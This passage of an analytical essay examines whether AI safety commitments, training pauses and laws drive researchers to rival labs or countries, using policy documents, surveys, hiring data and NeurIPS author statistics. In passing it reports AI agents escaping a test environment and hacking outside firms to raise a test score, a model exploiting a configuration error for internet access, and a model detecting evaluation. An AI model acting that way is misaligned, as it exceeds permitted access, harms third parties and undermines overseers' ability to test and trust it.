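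OpenAI's stated reason is that its own safeguards achieve less once a competitor's unprotected system is available. For example, refusing to help a criminal on ChatGPT prevents less harm if the criminal can get help from the other system. The clause does not mention researchers leaving.

In a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) attributes the clause to competitive pressure. She argues that every week a company holds back, its competitors can win over more customers, more investors and the best researchers. This is a plausible account of the pressure on OpenAI, but Rodriguez offers no evidence that fear of losing researchers led to the clause.

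The clause may help OpenAI keep staff, whether or not that was its purpose. A capability researcher may worry that safeguards will hold back their work for years while a competitor sells a similar model, and the clause gives them some assurance that OpenAI could respond. But it also makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves. The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

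### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions relied on if-then commitments, under which Anthropic was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic treated these safeguards as a requirement for training and launching new models, but left those for the most capable future models largely undefined.

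The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes its plans for further safeguards in a roadmap, as goals that it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outside experts review the reports in certain circumstances.

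Version 3.0 still provides for delaying development, but only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. If several senior researchers left and helped a competitor catch up, Anthropic would no longer be ahead, and the condition for a delay would no longer hold.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And Anthropic thought the requirements for more capable models might be very hard or impossible for one company to meet alone. Its example was a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers, a standard that the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible" to achieve.

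Loss of staff is not among these reasons. Even competition between companies is mostly implied, through the difficulty of acting alone and a remark that governments had begun to put competitiveness first. A company might deliberately leave out a fear of resignations, since admitting it would show employees how much power they had.

Anthropic's experience gave it little reason to fear losing researchers over safety requirements. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters to block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It later described the cost to the company as reasonable. In 2025 it also hired far more researchers than it lost. But the filters mainly affected users, so this is weak evidence of how researchers would react to a rule that stopped them from training models.

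### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also had early evidence that one of these models, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

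OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. When OpenAI published it on 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI also began to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. Like the pause, this monitoring was a strict requirement that OpenAI had imposed on itself. The company estimated that monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. At that rate, a team with 1,000 chips that had to monitor all its work would have about 833 left for the work itself.

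OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

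No departure from OpenAI has been publicly linked to either pause. Neither the company's detailed account of the August measures' drawbacks nor press reports on the resumption in October mentioned resignations. Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, announced in August that he was leaving to start a company, and he expressed confidence in OpenAI. The exits that attracted attention that autumn came from a dispute over whether OpenAI was doing too little for safety. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", and defended the decision after the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

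This evidence is limited because researchers often leave without giving a reason, and those with a lot of unvested stock may wait before resigning. Infobae's review of departures from OpenAI found causes including safety disagreements, cancelled projects, illness and new opportunities, so a resignation caused by a pause could be hard to recognise. Still, a mass threat to leave like the one in 2023 would have been very hard to hide.

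The pauses were also fairly easy for staff to accept because two weeks is a short interruption. If investors discount future profits by 20 per cent a year, delaying them all by two weeks lowers the value of the shares by about 0.7 per cent. A delay of a little over three months would lower it by 5 per cent, the point at which the researcher in the stay-or-leave model would have left. This assumes that no customers switch to a competitor during the delay, so the real limit could be shorter.

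Employees also had other work to do. OpenAI said the first pause did not stop all research, and some work resumed under stricter controls. Altman told TIME that the slowdown had moved researchers and computing power to alignment and monitoring, according to the newsletter The Deep View. This resembles the planned alternative work the LessWrong post recommended. Anthropic had similarly moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onwards, although competitors are less likely to bid for product engineers than for capability researchers.

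Anthropic, one of the most obvious destinations for someone who did want to leave, had slowed down too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own systems. Both companies were reportedly preparing to list their shares on the stock market, which gave employees another reason to stay. Nolan writes that a company that slows down may lose customers to a competitor with a more capable model, but she does not mention the loss of researchers.

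The pauses also did not show that OpenAI would keep a finished product off the market for long. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told the company that they could not establish whether Astra was safe, partly because the model often detected that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers lose much less when their model is released a few weeks late than when it is never released.

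Many employees also wanted their companies to be more careful. More than 1,100 people at leading developers had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and some in the industry credited it with bringing about the pauses. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes other ways researchers were putting pressure on company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California.

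OpenAI gave Curi a different explanation, saying that its policy positions depended on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly the models were advancing. Other sources told her that executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI. But one OpenAI investor thought that chief executives now had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

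## Researchers who want stricter safety rules

The investor who thought chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep their best people was describing how competition for researchers can also support strict safety rules. If enough of these scarce researchers prefer a careful employer, a strict rule helps a company recruit, and a company that drops the rule may lose staff. The size of this effect depends on how many researchers have that preference and what they would give up to work for such an employer.

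### Accepting lower pay for a better employer

Compensating differentials can raise or lower pay. Employers pay extra for night shifts because most people dislike them, and can pay less for a job with a feature that people like. The size of the discount depends on how much pay the last person the employer needs to hire would give up. Suppose competitors pay $5 million and there are 500 qualified researchers. A hundred would accept $1 million less to work for a cautious company, another 150 would accept $0.2 million less, and the other 250 don't care how cautious the company is. If a cautious company pays everyone the same, it can pay $4 million each when it needs 80 people, but has to pay $4.8 million when it needs 200 and the full $5 million when it needs 400.

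Such discounts are hard to measure because the ablest people often get both higher pay and better conditions. To address this, the economist Scott Stern studied biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each one received. Jobs with more freedom to do and publish science tended to pay less. This pattern did not hold when he compared offers across different biologists.

Scientists also differ widely in what they would give up. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing without extra pay, while more able and better-trained scientists tended to want more money in return.

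Publishing helps a scientist's own career, whereas an AI safety rule mostly protects other people. Experiments on employers' social responsibility are therefore a closer comparison. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two, both with online workers who did not know they were taking part in research. In the first, 434 workers stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task, some of them after reading about the employer's gifts to charity. Those who had read the message asked for an average of 14.0 cents, about 11 per cent less than the 15.8 cents the others wanted, but the difference was only marginally significant. The effect was much stronger among workers with perfect ratings. Without the message, they wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, and with it they gave up most of that premium.

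In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs, and 79 freelancers bid. Those who had read a message saying that the company aimed to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, compared with $131 for the rest. The gap shrank to about $33 when Burbano removed the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the workers. The message also said that the company provided an excellent service, which may have affected the bids too.

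Answers to Burbano's survey suggest that workers took the charity message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. A safety rule may not reassure capability researchers in the same way, especially if it reduces their computing power.

*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) studied people looking for ordinary jobs in Brazil. They rated invented job advertisements, knowing that they would be sent real ones that matched their preferences. They valued good environmental, social and governance practices at about 10 per cent of average wages, and the preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. For the researcher in the stay-or-leave model, 10 per cent of a $5 million package would be $0.5 million, less than the $0.8 million needed to keep them through a pause. But the percentage could be quite different for people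 this well paid, because someone who already has $20 million may find it easier to turn down another million.

### Why researchers have moved to Anthropic

Anthropic presents itself as the cautious developer, and it has been unusually good at attracting and keeping staff. SignalFire (2025) found that Anthropic kept a larger share of its hires for two years than DeepMind or OpenAI did. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

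SignalFire took the retention figures from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always keep up to date. In its method note, it does not mention adjusting the movement ratios for company size, which could change them a lot. If 2 per cent of the engineers at a company of 4,000 move to a company of 1,000, and 2 per cent move the other way, the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, even though both groups are equally likely to move. SignalFire itself thought some of the flow was natural, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

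It attributed the rest to Anthropic's openness to unconventional thinkers, the autonomy it gives employees, flexible working, clear career paths and the popularity of its Claude models among developers. The list did not include safety, which Nolan added when she reported the figures, citing Jan Leike's move from OpenAI. But one prominent safety researcher's move can't show what thousands of engineers wanted.

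Later data are less striking or measure something else. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* reported SignalFire figures from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left the new AI companies out of its long-term retention analysis because they had not existed long enough. The firm's June 2026 annual report, SignalFire (2026), found that AI companies' staffing was coming to resemble that of big technology companies, but it did not update their retention or movement ratios.

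The best recent figures come from the data company Zeki, which found a much larger lead for Anthropic, with 22 hires for every departure in 2025. But Zeki also found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by 152 per cent a year, and a company growing that fast has few long-serving employees who might want a change. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic and 21 per cent to Meta, according to Nolan. If caution were the main attraction, Meta would be a surprising second choice. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

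Expected gains on shares are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. The stock units that Anthropic granted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in June 2025 more than tripled in value by the end of that year. A researcher who expected similar gains could have accepted a lower salary at Anthropic for the money. Outsiders would see someone taking less pay to work for a cautious company, even though the researcher did not care about caution at all.

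TechRepublic reported, alongside the retention figures, that Amodei has refused to match Meta's enormous pay packages. His refusal suggests he thought Anthropic had other attractions, but the figures can't confirm this because they cover people hired before Meta's bidding began. More recently, a source told Axios that Amodei worries new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission. His worry fits the hiring example above. A company of a few hundred people can fill its jobs with researchers who care about safety, but Anthropic now employs thousands and may have run out of such candidates for some roles.

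Anthropic also loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, yet it remained the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in the year ending August 2026. Some of them moved before the change, and recruits may care more about a company's general reputation than the wording of its policy. Still, if many had joined for the strict commitments, loosening them should have made Anthropic noticeably less attractive.

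### What AI researchers tell surveys

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 73 per cent of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping someone make biological weapons. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and concludes that AI experts broadly support both regulation and safety measures.

However, researchers can support safeguards without wanting a law. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, such as pain. On a scale where zero is neutral, 253 researchers rated immediate government regulation at −0.09 on average, while 372 members of the public rated it at 0.81. Researchers gave a higher rating, 0.79, to developers putting safeguards in place now. They opposed a government ban (−0.91), but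 opposed even more strongly the idea that governments should never regulate such systems (−1.17). These answers concern one unusual risk and may not apply to rules on dangerous abilities.

Survey respondents may also be unrepresentative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had 111 participants and an estimated response rate of 10 per cent, which is typical for surveys of AI experts. Its author warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part. When so few people reply, differences in willingness to reply can change the result a lot. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers want strict rules. If 20 per cent of them reply, but only 7.5 per cent of the other 800 do, the survey receives 40 answers in favour and 60 against, so support appears to be 40 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

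### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published a joint statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

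Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that more than 1,100 people from nearly a dozen companies signed the statement on the first day. A day later there were 1,224 signatories, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman. Several of them direct work on making models more capable, so support extended well beyond safety specialists. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

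The statement does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" but wanted companies to have the option of one, with support from an outside party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not specify what the tools would be or when anyone should use them.

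A researcher could therefore sign the statement and still leave a company that paused alone. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no single participant was willing to stop. Schulman also had joint action in mind, and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. The statement is good evidence that many researchers would accept a rule with wide coverage, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a strict rule at their own company alone. Zvi also noticed that employees of xAI, now part of SpaceX, were conspicuously missing from the signatories.

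The signatories were also a small minority of staff. Andrew Trask compared their numbers with each company's headcount on LinkedIn that day, and Zvi reproduced the results.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages probably understate support among researchers. The totals include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, and some employees may have agreed with the statement but disliked signing public letters. Zvi thought that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people had signed. A small group can also be very influential if it includes people who are hard to replace, such as the few who have led a frontier training run.

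But most people gave up very little by signing. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the company's chief executive. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job, or stayed through a long pause while their shares lost value, would give much stronger evidence of how much they cared. Stern compared job offers made to the same biologist, but nobody appears to have done the same for AI researchers with offers from more and less cautious companies.

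### Staff protests and a conditional work stoppage

Researchers who want more caution can also press their current employer for it. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that their scarcity gives them unusual power. An ordinary software company could fill most of its jobs from thousands of candidates, but losing staff can be fatal to an AI developer. The commentary cites employees who have used this power to oppose military contracts, ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company and publish open letters calling for more protection for whistleblowers.

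The commentary also cites the 2023 campaign to bring back Sam Altman, in which OpenAI employees used the same power to overrule the board. A shortage of researchers helps staff get what they want, whether or not their demands make the company more careful.

Their power also has limits. A training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company's leaders control the money. A single employee probably could not stop a release they considered too risky. The commentary suggests that staff could elect a representative to the board or form a works council, a body through which employees formally advise managers. Either would let staff object without threatening to resign. It might also protect those who speak up, which has been a concern since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

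A proposal posted online in 2026 goes further and calls for a coordinated work stoppage. Researchers would pledge to stop capability work for a set number of months, but the pledge would take effect only if enough of their peers at other frontier developers signed too. The proposal suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and surveying researchers first to find out what terms they might accept.

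The condition is meant to solve a problem that companies also face when they pause alone, which is that competitors carry on. A researcher who stops alone damages their career and barely slows the field. If thousands stop together, fewer competitors can take advantage. Participants could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. A public website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Even if the pledge never took effect, the public could see how many researchers were willing to make a real sacrifice.

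The proposal faces serious practical difficulties. The organisers would have to check that signatories really worked at these companies without their employers finding out. People who walked out could be fired, and a foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find another US sponsor. Chinese researchers might attract their government's attention. One commenter estimated that the less careful companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would fail unless xAI's staff joined. The person who proposed it could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it up.

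The stoppage would also work only while companies still needed their researchers, and AI may be reducing that need by taking over some of their work.

### Resignations over too little caution

Some researchers have left because they thought their employer was not careful enough. The best-known case is Leike, who criticized OpenAI when he left in 2024 and then moved to Anthropic. Moves like his should reward cautious companies. In this case, OpenAI lost an experienced safety researcher to a competitor with a better reputation for safety.

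Anthropic had a similar resignation in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A researcher who considers even Anthropic too reckless has few other frontier developers to choose from. If that researcher leaves the field, no cautious competitor gains, and the company loses much less than it would if its staff could all move to a safer rival.

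Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. But he thought Anthropic was trying its best. He and Coxon evidently shared much the same fear but disagreed about whether to stay at the company.

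A resignation can strengthen safety by drawing public attention to a problem and making threats to leave more believable, but it can also remove someone who would have objected to the next bad decision. Suppose 20 people on a team of 100 would oppose dropping a safety test. If ten of them resign and only one of their ten replacements would also oppose it, 11 opponents remain. The Brookings commentary describes this as less of a concern because it predicts that the people who take over will often have similar ideas.

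Research on other jobs gives some reason to expect a change in who remains. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) found that Swiss industries with a reputation for immorality paid higher wages, even after accounting for many differences between workers and jobs. In the paper's laboratory experiments, people who cared less about acting morally were more likely to end up in dishonest work that reduced donations to good causes.

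One of the experiments resembles the choice that Coxon and Hubinger faced. The number of workers hired was fixed, so refusing the immoral job could not prevent the harm, because someone else would do it. A person who took the job could give up some money to reduce the harm. Anyone who cared only about results had a good reason to take the job, but people with stronger moral concerns still tended to avoid it.

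The workers who did take the immoral job were unexpectedly willing to reduce the harm, and did so more often than workers in a comparable beneficial job increased the benefit. Schneider and his co-authors are unsure why, but suggest that higher pay may have made generosity easier to afford. AI work differs from this experiment because researchers disagree about whether building advanced models is wrong, and many think a careful developer does good. Still, the result suggests that a company could lose some of its most principled staff and keep others who would reduce harm if given the chance.

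## Do strict rules drive AI researchers to other jurisdictions?

Researchers who can't escape a strict law by changing employers might still escape it by moving to another state or country. Opponents of AI safety laws often predict that researchers will leave for somewhere less strict and take the industry with them. Whether moving would help researchers avoid a law depends on what it covers, because many laws apply to a company's products wherever its staff live.

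### Predictions about California and Europe

In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols. In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, who warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

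OpenAI expected engineers to leave "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere", which suggests that they would follow the jobs. It did not estimate how many would leave or claim that they would object to working under safety protocols. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead, which would have applied in every state, so an engineer would have had no reason to move from San Francisco to Austin to avoid them.

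Nobody could test the prediction, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight of large companies.

Companies gave similar warnings in Europe. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A month later, executives from more than 150 companies, including Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that the act could lead innovative companies to move abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites two British examples. OpenAI told a UK government consultation on copyright that "talent will concentrate where AI development and model training take place". In a survey by Tech Nation, an organisation that supports start-ups, 43 per cent of UK founders said they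 were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country. But founders who consider moving may not do so, and in its evidence Tech Nation emphasised shortages of skilled staff and growth capital, not safety rules.

One supporter of a worldwide pause in advanced AI development warned that if only some countries paused, many researchers would go elsewhere to keep building larger models. They still thought, with very little confidence, that a pause imposed by US law would probably be good even without progress on international enforcement, because it would show other countries how serious the danger was.

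These warnings combine several events that can happen separately. An engineer can move from San Francisco to London and keep the same employer. A company can register its headquarters in another state and leave its laboratory where it is. It can also withhold a product from one market without moving anyone. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe because of legal uncertainty, according to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, three scholars who study how companies and governments respond to AI rules. These decisions made European customers wait without requiring any researcher to move.

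### What a company has to move to escape a rule

Many safety laws apply to the models sold in a place, whoever built them. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the prediction that companies would flee a "tired argument" because SB 1047 would have covered businesses serving Californians, wherever those businesses were based. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains that the AI Act also applies equally to providers inside and outside the EU, and that foreign providers have to appoint a representative there. If a San Francisco developer moved all its researchers to Nevada, it would still have to follow such a law to sell its models in California or Europe.

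Whether a rule on training applies may depend on where the computers are. Suppose California banned training runs above a certain size within the state. A company could rent a data centre in Texas, and its researchers could direct the run from San Francisco. California could try to prevent this by applying the ban to every company that did business in the state, wherever its computers were.

Moving researchers abroad helps a company avoid a rule only if the rule applies to their research. For example, a government might forbid experiments in which AI models redesign their own training, even if the company never sold the result. A team that wanted to continue those experiments would have to work in another country.

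| What the rule applies to | How a company could escape it | Would researchers have to move? |
|---|---|---|
| Models sold in the jurisdiction | Stop selling there | No |
| Training on computers in the jurisdiction | Train somewhere else | Not if they can work remotely |
| Companies with headquarters in the jurisdiction | Move the headquarters | Not necessarily |
| Research done in the jurisdiction | Do the research somewhere else | Yes |

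Moving operations to a place with looser rules is a form of regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri and his co-authors model it as a series of choices. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or strengthen enforcement, for instance by extending its law to foreign companies whose products affect its residents. A company that still doesn't want to comply can leave the market.

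Leaving a large market is expensive. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year in the EU and $100 million in a small country, and that a strict rule would cost it $500 million a year in either place. It would comply in the EU and withdraw from the small country, wherever its researchers live.

Some companies may follow a strict rule even in places where it does not apply. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson sets out when companies would do this with a California law. The state needs a large market, the ability to regulate and a preference for strict standards. Companies must also be unable to avoid the law by moving, or to comply only in California. A company can easily turn on a content filter for Californian users alone, but training a separate model for them would be much harder. A rule about how companies train models is therefore more likely to have effects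 outside the state than a rule about content filters.

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's rules will become a global standard for AI any time soon. They expect governments to keep their own rules on what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure, and to cooperate only where it brings economic benefits. They also think President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety measures, may have encouraged companies to shift operations to the United States. A European start-up that moved there would still have to follow the AI Act when selling to Europeans.

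However, laws on products have gaps. A law that covers only models on sale does not apply to a model that a company trains abroad and uses solely for its own research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that developers can avoid the AI Act even though it reaches beyond Europe. A government may also struggle to punish a company that has no staff or property in its territory. A government worried about dangerous models inside a company may therefore want to regulate training or research directly, but researchers can escape a rule on research by moving.

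### How strong the incentive to move is

The rules adopted or seriously proposed in the United States by 2025 gave companies little reason to relocate. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of California's transparency act (SB 53), New York's similar RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, had estimated annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. The post assumes that similar testing would cost a company $25 million, or about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People at AI companies thought the full cost, including staff time and delays, would be about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of the cost of training. Outside audits and technology to verify the location of chips might add another 1 per cent.

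A company is unlikely to move a laboratory abroad to save so little. But the percentages depend on an estimate of training costs. If a model cost $2.5 billion to train and complying with the law still cost $250 million, compliance would equal 10 per cent of the training cost. The compliance estimate also covers laws that mostly require companies to test models and publish information. A strict requirement that kept a finished model off the market for six months would cost far more, and according to the post, future rules might slow American AI substantially.

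A researcher may not emigrate even if a rule is costly to them. In the stay-or-leave model, raising the cost of moving from $0.5 million to $1.5 million kept the researcher from leaving. Someone who moves abroad may need a visa, a school for their children and a job for their partner, so the higher figure could easily be realistic. A national rule would therefore drive out fewer people than a similar rule at one company, if foreign employers did not offer much more money.

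A capability researcher who moves abroad also needs computing power there. Astral Codex Ten and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* both put America's computing power at about ten times China's. A researcher who left for China because the United States had paused training would have to compete with Chinese researchers for a much smaller supply. Researchers would have less reason to stay if American companies built large data centres in countries outside the pause.

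*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also argues that the threat of lost talent and investment is overstated. It relies partly on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that digital regulation can be costly, especially for small firms, but attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Her examples include the EU's privacy and competition laws, which do not stop anyone from training a model, so her argument applies better to moderate AI rules than to strict ones. The article's evidence that investors welcome clear rules is even weaker here, because it comes from a survey about digital assets.

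Companies have also threatened to move for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025 Anthropic warned the US government that developers might have to relocate overseas if the country could not meet their energy needs. Cheap electricity would mainly attract data centres, though, which researchers can use remotely.

China's experience suggests that binding rules need not prevent a country from attracting researchers. Since 2023, China has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu reportedly had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed their assessment. But these rules do not restrict most internal research. They apply to products for the public, so a researcher working on a product for China could not avoid them by moving abroad.

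### Where leading researchers work

The best recent data on where researchers live come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Carnegie studied researchers with papers at the 2025 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), one of the main conferences for AI research. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers that year, with 25,677 authors, and Carnegie used AI tools to examine more than 10,000 of those authors. It defined a researcher's origin as the country of their undergraduate degree, and compared the results with those of a smaller study of the 2022 conference.

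| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors in the US for each US-origin author in China | 46 | 30 |

The United States kept 89 per cent of the researchers who took their first degree there, compared with 77 per cent for South Korea and 60 per cent for Europe. It also had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from migration, while China had a net loss of 1,729. China's larger share in 2025 therefore came from educating far more researchers and keeping more of them, not from attracting large numbers of Americans.

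The number of researchers in the United States could have grown even as the American share fell. A 34 per cent share of the 2025 authors is about 8,700 people. If the 2022 conference had 12,000 authors, an illustrative figure, the American share would have been about 5,500 people. The country would then have gained more than 3,000 researchers while its share dropped by 12 percentage points.

Separate figures from The Economist, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, support the broad trend. Half of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019.

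These changes do not fit the theory that strict safety rules drive researchers away. China had binding rules on generative AI for most of the period and kept more of its researchers. The United States had no strict federal law on frontier models, yet its share fell. Europe adopted the AI Act and became slightly more attractive as a place to work, although Carnegie found that it declined on other measures. Carnegie's European figures are also an imperfect guide to the AI Act's effect, because they appear to include Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

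However, the data do not rule out an effect from regulation, because pay, visas, capital and access to computing power were also changing. Carnegie attributes China's improved retention to its booming AI industry, which made jobs easier to find, and to tighter American visa restrictions. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan said that five or ten years earlier, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but by 2025 China offered many opportunities at the frontier. A doctoral student in Texas estimated in the same article that 70 per cent of the Chinese researchers around them stayed in the United States and 30 per cent went home.

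The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of 356 people who wrote the seven main papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. More than half had never held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States later returned to China, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they would. The United States had no strict AI safety laws, so such laws can hardly have driven them away.

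NeurIPS authors are also an imperfect sample of the people frontier developers compete for. Many companies keep their most valuable methods secret, so someone who leads a large training run may publish nothing for years. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022, but Peking University did by 2025. Google may have employed fewer leading researchers by then or let them publish less.

Carnegie's data can't show whether the newest laws drove researchers away, because the data come from papers submitted in May 2025. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began that August, and Newsom signed California's transparency act in September. Carnegie reports no outflow that it links to either law. A study that could detect one would need later data, and would have to count researchers in California separately from those in the rest of the United States and compare them with similar researchers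 in places that had no new law.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta kept their headquarters in California after Newsom signed the transparency act. But that act is not very strict, so their decision to stay is weak evidence of how they would respond to a tougher law.

### Visas

Immigration policy affects where researchers work more directly than safety rules do, because a country can refuse to let someone in. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe America's strength in AI as built on Chinese talent in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* The Carnegie Endowment found that the share of researchers in the United States with a Chinese undergraduate degree rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, despite tighter restrictions.

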